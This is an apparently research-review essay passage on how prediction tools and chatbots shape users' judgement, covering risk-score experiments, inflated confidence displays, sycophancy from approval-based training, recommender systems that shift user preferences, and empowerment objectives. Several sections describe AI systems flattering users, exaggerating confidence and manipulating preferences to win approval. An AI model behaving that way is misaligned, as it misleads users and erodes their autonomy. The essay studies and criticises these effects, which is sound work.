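The form also records much of the caseworkers' own opinion. In a statistical model of the overall risk rating, the strongest predictor was the parents' cooperation with the agency, which caseworkers rate from their own impressions. This rating measures how parents respond to the agency, not whether the agency's help makes the child safer. A caseworker who later consults an algorithm built on such ratings may mistake its score for independent evidence, although the score partly reflects her colleagues' impressions of which parents were difficult.

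Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, combined an ethnography of an agency in Milwaukee with an analysis of casenotes. He found that the algorithms measured risk differently from how people in the field understood it, which led to unreliable decisions and conflicts at work. The algorithms used the characteristics of individual clients that were easiest to count. They left out harm from the system itself, such as heavy surveillance of parents, and a score calculated at one moment could not reflect how risks rose and fell during a case.

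### Why builders settle for easy targets

The data often contain many usable targets, and the builder has to balance how well each one matches the goal against how well a model can predict it. Guo and colleagues tested how people make this choice when software can train and evaluate a model for any target almost instantly.

The researchers recruited 48 students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. In one task, the students imagined working for a university that wanted to find students with mental health problems during the COVID-19 pandemic and offer them therapy. The data did not record who had such problems. Participants could choose one of ten survey answers as the target, ranging from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing, or join two of them with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. A second task concerned falling academic performance.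 In both tasks, they deliberately made the more relevant targets harder to predict.

Each participant did both tasks, using two of four versions of the software. The basic version trained models on request but recommended nothing. The second ranked the targets by sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds. The third ranked them by relevance, which a language model estimated from the wording. The fourth placed targets at the top if no other target beat them on both measures.

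Participants using the basic version or the sensitivity ranking chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen with the other two versions. Users of the basic version typically started with highly relevant targets and drifted towards ones with better scores, and they did not seem to notice how far they had moved. Participants rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average, whichever version they used.

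Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias" and suggest that fast feedback encourages it. That is plausible, because it is easier to pursue a higher number than a judgement about meaning. But all four versions of the software gave fast feedback and differed in what else they displayed, so the experiment did not test the effect of speed.

The evidence that a relevance score corrects the bias is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers measured the relevance of the final choices with the same language model that had produced the displayed scores, so people who followed the display were bound to do well. When they measured relevance by the participants' own comparisons of targets, the pattern was the same, but the difference between the basic version and the one that combined both measures was no longer statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.066). The participants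 were students, and a psychiatrist or an experienced administrator might resist a target like hand-washing for longer.

Predicting an easier target is sometimes reasonable. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning 12 hours ahead, but the early signs may be too faint for that, and a reliable warning 3 or 6 hours ahead could be more useful. The tool can display how far ahead it predicts, so the doctor can see what she is giving up. But a user who sees only "high risk of mental health problems" can't tell that the builder chose a less relevant target to get a better score.

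### When the prediction is only one consideration

With better targets, users would still have to weigh a prediction against other considerations. A judge deciding on pretrial detention has to consider the defendant's liberty, his ability to prepare a defence and the hardship to his family, as well as the risk of releasing him. The same fact can count in both directions, as when youth raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending but a judge regards it as a reason for leniency. Judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants even when those defendants had high risk scores.

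In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a risk tool changes how much weight people give to risk, as well as their estimate of it. People who support these tools in government often assume that officials will take the better estimate and weigh it as before.

If a judge detains more people after seeing a risk score, her decisions alone don't show why. She may have learned that they are riskier than she thought, or she may have become less willing to accept the same risk. Only the second is a change in how she weighs risk. Earlier experiments could not be used to separate the two explanations. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), for example, gave 340 judges simulated sentencing decisions. Showing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely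 to imprison a well-off one, but the researchers compared only the decisions, so the reason remained unclear.

Green and Chen recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 2,140 who passed their quality checks. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. A tutorial explained to both groups that risk was only one of several factors to weigh. Judges also had to think about liberty, and loan officers had to think about supporting applicants with low incomes.

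The researchers built a model for each setting, one from records of 47,141 felony defendants and the other from records of 45,218 loans. Both were about as accurate as similar tools in use. The models displayed risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, without recommending a decision. This was a good design by the standards of the previous section because it left the threshold to the user.

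Within each setting, Green and Chen divided participants in two ways:

| | Saw only the person's profile | Saw the profile and the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated the risk (a quarter of participants) | Estimates without the tool | Estimates with the tool |
| Made the decision (three quarters) | Decisions without the tool | Decisions with the tool |

Green and Chen took a decision-maker's "perceived risk" to be the average estimate that other participants gave for the same defendant or applicant, with or without the tool to match the decision-maker's own condition. Asking everyone for both an estimate and a decision would have been simpler, but writing down an estimate makes participants think about risk even without the tool, which could have hidden the effect they were testing for.

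They then fitted a regression, a formula that relates decisions to perceived risk. Leaving out the terms that allow for differences between participants, between cases and between stages of the task, it is

log-odds of refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × (risk × shown).

A refusal is a detention or a rejected loan. Risk is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 if the participant saw the tool and 0 if not. If the tool changes only people's estimates, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk should decide the same way with or without it. A positive c means the tool makes them more cautious at every level of risk, and a positive d means it makes their decisions depend more strongly on risk.

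For loans, the estimates were a = −4.15, b = 0.60, c = 0.74 and d = 0.05, with d too small to distinguish from zero. At a perceived risk of 30%, the log-odds of rejection are −4.15 + 3 × 0.60 = −2.35 without the tool, a probability of about 9%. With the tool, they are −1.46, or about 19%. In the pretrial setting, a was −2.74, b was 0.60, c was −1.14 and d was 0.27. The formula then gives these rates of refusal:

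| Setting | Perceived risk | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Pretrial | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Loans | 30% | 9% | 19% |
| Loans | 50% | 24% | 46% |

In the pretrial setting, the tool made participants more lenient below a perceived risk of about 42% and harsher above it. In the loans setting, it made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk. Green and Chen do not know why the effects differed, but they suggest that people may already think about risk when dealing with defendants. The tool would then have strengthened an existing habit in the pretrial setting and introduced a new worry in lending.

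In the raw results for loans, the tool reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. The lower perceived risk should have led participants to reject fewer applicants, but the rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

To measure the effect of the change in weighing, Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 people. They compared the results when the tool changed only the estimates with the results when it also changed the weighing, as it had in the experiment. For loans, better estimates alone would have reduced the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the changed weighing, the rate was 23.2%. In the paper's abstract, Green and Chen describe this difference of 8.3 percentage points as an 8.3% reduction in government aid.

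In the pretrial simulation, the change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. It also reduced detention in both groups, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the jail population could regard this as an improvement, but it is still open to the objection that nobody chose it. The tool's builders had not intended the change, and participants did not seem to recognise it. Those who saw the tool even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

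### How far the result can be trusted

The participants were laypeople rather than judges or loan officers, and their decisions did not affect real defendants. Green and Chen acknowledge this, but respond that judges and financial professionals share many of the biases that laypeople show in experiments. This makes a similar effect among professionals plausible but does not establish its size.

A less obvious weakness is that the decision-makers never stated a risk estimate. The method assumes that they took in the tool's prediction as fully as the people who made estimates, but only the estimators earned a bonus for accuracy. If the decision-makers had ignored the tool entirely, they would have rejected about as many loans as before, and this would have appeared in the regression as increased caution. Applicants whose perceived risk fell further tended to fare better, so the decision-makers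 did not ignore the tool entirely, but partial neglect could still account for some of the 8.3 points.

Averaging could also have affected the pretrial result. If the tool brought people's risk estimates closer together, the average estimate would be closer to each person's own, and decisions would appear to follow risk more closely even if nobody weighed it differently. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the tool simply made people more confident in their estimates.

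*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an online experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants estimated the probability of rearrest and made a yes-or-no decision. No fixed rule connected their estimates to their decisions. This supports Green and Chen's choice to study estimates and decisions separately, but it also suggests that an average of other people's estimates is only a rough guide to what any one person was thinking.

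No direct replication of Green and Chen's experiment seems to have appeared, and the evidence from working judges is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia followed risk scores to some extent but used them less over time, and that a randomised trial of a pretrial tool found little overall effect on decisions. Professionals may also use scores for purposes that a laboratory experiment leaves out. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage conflicting pressures from their institutions. None of this work separates changes in judges' estimates of risk from changes in the weight they give it, as Green and Chen's design does. Their experiment shows that a tool that only predicts risk may still affect how users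 weigh it, but not how often this happens in a courtroom.

### Is prediction a legitimate basis for such decisions?

Some critics object even to well-designed scores. Wang and colleagues apply the term "predictive optimization" to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer justifies them.

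Their case rests on seven recurring faults. One is the mismatch between construct and target. Another is that a good prediction may not identify a good action. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because her family is moving, extra tutoring won't help. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets a higher bail because of a risk score, which makes reoffending more likely. The other five faults are training data that do not match the population, the limited predictability of people's lives, unequal performance between groups, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and people's attempts to game the system.

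They looked for all seven faults in eight systems, in areas such as criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and credit, and found at least partial evidence of every fault in every system. Partial evidence could mean a problem in a closely related system or their own analysis, so the result is less conclusive than it sounds. They attribute many of the gaps in the evidence to developers' secrecy, which is a reason to demand disclosure but does not show that the faults are present.

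The argument is also narrower than the word "illegitimate" suggests. Its central claim is that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise, so a developer could answer it by promising less. The argument gives less space to the point most relevant to users' autonomy, which is that such systems lack open deliberation about competing values and that an agency that buys one effectively hands policy-making to its developer. Green and Chen's experiment adds to this worry because it suggests that the balance of values may shift even when an official makes the final decision.

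*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) argues that a judge who uses the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, loses autonomy over which information enters the decision, because the tool's nine factors will always play a part. This overstates the loss, since she can still consider anything else in the file. But the score does not distinguish a defendant who missed a court date because he was in hospital from one who fled, so she has to notice the difference and allow for it herself.

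Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives are worse, because unaided officials also rely on stand-ins, which nobody can inspect. A judge's sense of who will reoffend comes largely from people whom the police caught again, so it may contain the same bias as a model of arrests. Saxena and colleagues note that caseworkers' impressions of family risk vary widely, partly with the race and gender of both worker and family. Written rules also have faults. Wang and colleagues recount Johnson and Zhang's argument that officials who write eligibility rules often leave their goals vague, pick criteria by intuition and never test the results. A model at least has a stated target, which allowed Obermeyer and colleagues to find and criticise the use of costs.

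This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that removing the tool would restore sound judgement. Wang and colleagues concede that formal models can make discrimination easier to see, but answer that agencies could test written rules too, and that simple formulas an official can work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. The reply also depends on disclosure. If the builder keeps the target secret, or the official cannot change it, the target constrains her without being any more open than a colleague's intuition.

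A judge who privately uses a stand-in for what she must weigh affects only her own cases, but a tool's prediction target can affect cases in every court that buys the tool. A correction to the target can also reach all of those courts at once.

Even full disclosure would only tell users what the model predicts. Participants in Green and Chen's loans experiment knew exactly what the tool predicted, and the tool made their estimates more accurate. But with the tool, they were also more likely to refuse applicants at the same level of perceived risk. An audit of the tool's target, data and accuracy would not have explained this change.

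## What happens when a system is trained on the user's choices or approval?

In Green and Chen's experiment, the effect on how people weighed risk was accidental, because the risk models had learned only from records of past cases. Other systems learn from users' reactions. For example, a builder might train a tool to make doctors' final diagnoses more accurate, or a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly.

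A model trained to predict pathologists' past findings can reduce its loss only by predicting them better, because its outputs can't change those findings. If the loss depends on what the user does or feels, the model can also reduce it by changing the user. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever led to a good score, whether the output informed the user or influenced her without informing her.

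### Overstating confidence to improve the answer

Suppose a woman has to say whether a painting is Baroque or Renaissance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is Baroque. A calibrated model puts the chance at 60%, and she averages the two figures to get 45%, so she answers "Renaissance". If the screen had shown 80% instead, her average would have been 55% and she would have answered "Baroque". Over many such paintings, if her own opinion adds nothing to the model's, she would be right 60% of the time with the false figure and 40% of the time with the true one.

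Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea on people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first measured how people respond to advice. Participants recruited online answered 32 two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. For each question, they marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark. They moved it about half the time.

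The researchers used these data to train a model of the user, which predicted whether a person would move the mark and how far. They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would give this simulated user the lowest log loss on the final answer. If A is the log-odds of the answer that the advice favours, the displayed confidence was

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the model's actual confidence. Raising β to 1 turns 60% into 80%, as in the example above, and means that no advice is shown with less than 73% confidence. The formula never changes which answer the advice favours.

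In the final test, 50 new participants for each task saw either the original or the exaggerated advice, chosen at random. The exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British repeat of two tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across the American and British data was statistically significant.

However, the conditions favoured exaggeration. The "AI" advice was really the average of earlier participants' answers. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for participants on their own. Pushing people towards advice that much better than their own judgement will usually help them. The gains were largest in the two tasks with the best advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

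*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect on accuracy. In the study, 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. With truthful confidence (70%), the advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points with overstated confidence, because people accepted more wrong advice, and 6.5 points with understated confidence, because they rejected more correct advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence.

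The results are compatible. People in both experiments followed advice more when it looked more confident, but Vodrahalli and colleagues tuned the exaggeration to users who gave too little weight to much better advice, whereas Li and colleagues raised the average figure by ten points regardless of whether their users gave the advice too little weight. A builder can't know in advance which situation a particular user will be in. If the woman in the example had recognised the painter's signature, her estimate of 30% would have reflected information that the model lacked, and the 80% would have moved her away from that estimate.

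Exaggeration also builds in a threshold, because a display tuned for accuracy is tuned for people who act at 50%. Suppose a patient will accept a risky operation only if it has at least a 70% chance of working. He thinks the chance is 62%, and the model's estimate is 60%. If the display shows 60%, his estimate moves to 61% and he declines. If it shows 80%, his estimate rises to 71% and he has an operation that he should have refused by his own standard. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a builder could tune the display with a different loss function where mistakes are serious, but that would still impose the same trade-off between types of mistake on everybody.

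Their best defence is that people are bad at using probabilities. They describe the altered figure as a nudge that may help users understand what 70% confidence implies. The participants whose behaviour they modelled had been told how accurate the advice was, and many still relied on it too little. On this view, exaggerating the figure brings users closer to the conclusion they would have reached if they had combined the evidence well.

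But the nudge works only if she doesn't know about it. If she learns that the display adds 20 points, she can subtract them and return to 45%, and the builder would then have to show 100% to get her back to 55%. Disclosure also reduced trust in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, in which they told another 126 people whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three quarters of participants now recognised the problem, but participants also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more good advice, so the results were no better overall. A figure that changes a user's decision only while she mistakes it for the model's real estimate displaces her judgement rather than informing it, even when it makes her answer correct.

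### How approval becomes a reward

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no recorded correct answer, so its builders often train it on people's opinions of its answers. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the builders train a preference model, which gives each answer a number, r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

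1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The preference model gives each answer a number. If answers A and B have equal numbers, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 50%, and if A's number is higher by 1, it is 73%. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the raters' choices. The builders then use the model to reward the chatbot for answers with high numbers.

Suppose a patient writes that he is inclined to skip his biopsy. One answer explains his 20% risk and asks what worries him about the procedure. Another gives the same facts but opens by praising his good sense. If 60% of raters prefer the second, the preference model will score it higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then favours praise in answers to similar questions, and a franker answer has to gain 0.41 on other qualities to score as well. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting habit of agreeing with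 users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

The rater chooses right after reading, before anyone knows how the biopsy decision will turn out, so the preference model learns which answer people like at the time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that training now often also includes artificial examples based on written principles for the chatbot, though human feedback remains central.

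### What users of Claude approved of

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the chatbot Claude was weakening its users' control over their own lives, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

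Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by telling her the land is only scrub. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or her beliefs and values could stay intact, but she could send a public comment written by the chatbot that doesn't express her position.

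The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what the user really valued or what she did next, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

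| What could be distorted | Typical case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that others are spying on him | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user asks Claude whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict | None found |
| Actions | A user sends messages to a partner that Claude has written word for word | 0.018% |

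Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. Beliefs were mostly at risk because Claude endorsed what users already suspected, often at their request, and it rarely invented claims outright.

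To find out whether people liked these conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions. It was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but far below average where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually gone against their values. This last result is partly built into the method, because expressions of regret counted as signs.

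A company that trained on these ratings might therefore reward Claude for the conversations that worried the researchers. They tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models did so, using 360 invented prompts that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request for a moral verdict. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one that the preference model scored highest, first from a few of the answers and then from progressively more. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selections would have grown as the number of answers to choose from increased, but it stayed about the same. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not reproduce the bias in the raw ratings, though it did little to discourage disempowering answers.

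The ratings don't prove that people enjoy losing their autonomy. The measure of potential counts people who regularly ask what they should do, and some may be delegating on purpose, like the patient who asked his doctor to follow the hospital's rule. Those people had reason to be pleased, because they got what they asked for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. They also had no ratings of alternative responses from Claude, and people who rate conversations may be unusual.

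Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If a human rated a conversation mild and Claude rated it moderate, the ratings would count as agreeing, even though the difference determines whether the conversation is flagged as worrying. All of the data also come from one company's users, so the rates may not hold for other chatbots.

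### Do flattering chatbots change decisions?

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from differences in who seeks it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic AI in two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants. In one study, people read an AI's response to an invented quarrel. In the other, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship. Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for distortion in personal matters of this sort. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Everyone in the comparison also had AI advice, so it can't show whether people would have done better without any.

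In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, what to forecast for the stock market, or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

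The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. One would expect this to push people further in the direction they already favoured, widening the gap between those who leaned towards giving a lot and those who leaned towards giving little. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

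They moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and they moved significantly further apart in only one. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the facts and neglected considerations in its answers outweighed the flattery.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to mention a supporting argument, and it brought the groups together less than the ordinary one did. But the groups that used it ended up no further apart than those with no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Across 54 other models from eight companies, average sycophancy was about the same as the ordinary chatbot's, with no clear increase over time.

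The study covered many kinds of decision and measured actual choices, so it is strong evidence against the idea that a flattering chatbot must entrench whatever its user already thinks. It is weaker evidence about the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, because dividing money in an experiment is unlike deciding whether to leave a partner. Moving away from an initial leaning also doesn't show that a person has decided more autonomously. Someone who gives more to a stranger after talking to a chatbot may have thought of a consideration she had missed, or she may have adopted the chatbot's view of generosity. Participants were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but they could feel this confidence in either case.

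The evidence on what users want is also mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers even when these affected their judgement. The evidence may be mixed because people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann think current chatbots may already be close to the level people like best. If so, training on approval would keep chatbots as sycophantic as they are now rather than make them increasingly so.

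### Objectives that can change their own judge

Approval poses a further problem because the system's actions may change the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this. The standard mathematics of training by reward uses a fixed function R to assign a value to each action. The paper replaces R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and with it the function used to evaluate them.

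In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. As he is now, Bob doesn't want to see them and values each one at −100. But one is enough to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system makes three recommendations. The value of showing him a conspiracy theory each time depends on which Bob does the judging:

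| Whose view counts | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's view at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's original view | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's final view | 300 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's approval, counted at each moment, will change his views, because his later approval outweighs his early dislike. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommender systems that count clicks as they happen. They compare ordinary training on human ratings to judging a system by the user's views after it has influenced them, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The comparison is loose, since a rater usually reads one short exchange and is often not the person who will use the chatbot. Still, it explains why training can reward an answer for sounding authoritative or for hiding something the rater would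 have disliked.

Going by Bob's original view solves the problem in this example, but it fails if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The system will then keep him one, and if he loses interest on his own, it will try to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start and keeps encouraging the unhealthy thoughts he endorsed then, even if he would have come to question them.

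Optimising only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either. It rules out slow plans to change users, but it favours influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait, where the loss of trust only appears later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewarded influence people might not want or was so restrictive that the best action was often to do nothing.

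### Asking later and penalising influence

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction, with feedback collected once the consequences are known. For example, the patient who skipped his biopsy could rate the chatbot's advice a year later. The ratings in their study give some reason for hope, since users who realised they had acted against their values gave low ratings.

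But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high marks, and collecting feedback later will help only if they discover the mistake in the meantime. An investor discovers it when the investment fails, but the patient may never learn that he has a slow-growing tumour. Waiting can also make things worse, because it gives the system time to change the user's standards. After a year of conspiracy theories, Bob would be delighted with the recommendations, and his feedback would move training towards the bottom row of his table.

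Another proposal is to penalise the system for changing people's preferences. In a simple version, training would maximise

reward − λ × D,

where D measures how far the user's preferences have moved from where they would have been without the system, and λ sets how much that matters. Carroll and colleagues analyse the strictest form, which allows no difference at all. It protects Bob from conversion, but in most of their examples the only permitted policy was inaction.

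A smaller λ would allow more influence, but the penalty would still treat good and bad influence alike. A patient who learns from a chatbot that most biopsies find nothing dangerous may become less afraid of waiting. That counts as influence, so the chatbot would receive the same penalty as one that had frightened him into the opposite view. The builder would also need to know what the patient would have thought without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

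Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would be at least as happy with the system as without it. This would permit a language course that someone is glad of both as a beginner and once fluent. It would not permit any influence on Bob, because his earlier and later selves disagree.

### Empowerment

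A different approach avoids guessing what the person wants. It trains the system to increase what the person is able to do, which researchers measure by empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. The empowerment of a person in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose between actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result.

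If a person faces four doors that lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, because her choice determines which room she enters. If two of the doors lead to the same room, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If every door leads to a random room, it is zero, because her choice has no effect on where she goes. Her preferences among the rooms do not affect any of these values.

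In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a person's empowerment to the reward of an artificial assistant. To their knowledge, they were the first to use this idea successfully to help real people. In a simple simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. An assistant that guessed the destination from two candidates always freed the person if the true one was among them, but succeeded only 55% of the time if it wasn't. Sometimes it put a block on the true destination. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, though the person took longer to reach the destination than with an assistant that had the right candidates.

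They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A copilot that didn't know the site could alter the player's commands. True empowerment took too long to compute, so they used a rough substitute, rewarding the copilot according to how widely the craft's final positions varied after random moves. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. Players also rated their control higher with this copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

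*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and undo. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

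The method trains the assistant on finished programs, without any ratings. It cuts each program at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely each continuation is. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a limit. Suppose the limit is 80% and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 95%. Their combined probability is 81%, so the suggestion includes all three. If the fourth has a probability of 50%, the combined probability drops to 41%, and the assistant learns to stop before it.

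Predictability limits empowerment because the mutual information between what the programmer writes next and how the program turns out can't exceed the uncertainty about what she will write next. Predictable text therefore gives her little influence over the result, so she loses little by leaving it to the assistant.

In tests where a language model played the programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline that had learned from continuations of the same programs. Ellis and colleagues also asked 18 people to solve a programming problem with two assistants, one trained this way and one that used the same model without the training and was limited to short suggestions. The participants did not know which was which.

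| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for real use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. They show that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and left them less to undo. The suggestions were also about half as long, so it is harder to tell how much of this was due to stopping at the right places. Although the method needs no approval for training, the study judged it largely by approval, measuring what people accepted and preferred. It did not examine whether the finished programs reflected more of the programmers' own decisions. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which have a clear goal and little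 room for conflicting values.

### More options are not always more autonomy

Under the inequality behind Empower, predictable text can't give a programmer much influence, but unpredictable text may not either. For example, it is hard to guess whether she will call a variable "total" or "sum", but the choice hardly matters. A more serious problem is that a decision can be predictable across a population and still be the one that a particular person most needs to make. If 95% of patients above the hospital's threshold have had a biopsy, an assistant trained on their records would fill in "biopsy" as the obvious next step, even for a patient who would rather wait.

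Empowerment also doesn't account for what people want their options for. Du and colleagues found that if they gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering kept more options open than landing, but the goal of the game was to land. An assistant that maximised the biopsy patient's future options could similarly keep advising him to postpone the decision, since he can have a biopsy next month but can't undo one.

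People sometimes reduce their own options on purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. An assistant that counted the states she could reach would have a reason to place the order, because that gives her one more option. Whether placing it respects her autonomy depends on which request better expresses what she cares about, and the count doesn't measure that. Sharma and colleagues hold that a person who acts effectively on values that are not her own is not empowered, but a count of reachable states would give her the highest score.

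Finally, increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. If Du and colleagues' grid had contained a second person, the assistant could have freed the first by pushing a block into the second's path. Sharma and colleagues leave the similar question of users who disempower others through AI for future work. A decision-support tool that let a parole judge attach twenty new conditions to a prisoner's release would increase the judge's empowerment but could leave the prisoner with less freedom.

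## What does a test of the model alone leave out?

Builders also make choices for users after training, when someone tests the finished model on old records. The hospital may then buy the tool that scores best on the chosen metric. But every metric gives some weight to each kind of error, and the patient may weigh those errors differently. No doctor or patient takes part in such a test, so it can't show how people would decide with the tool.

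### The cost ratio inside an accuracy score

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two tools that output only "biopsy" or "no biopsy". It tests both on the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had cancer.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 60 | 90 |
| Cancers missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 18 | 180 |
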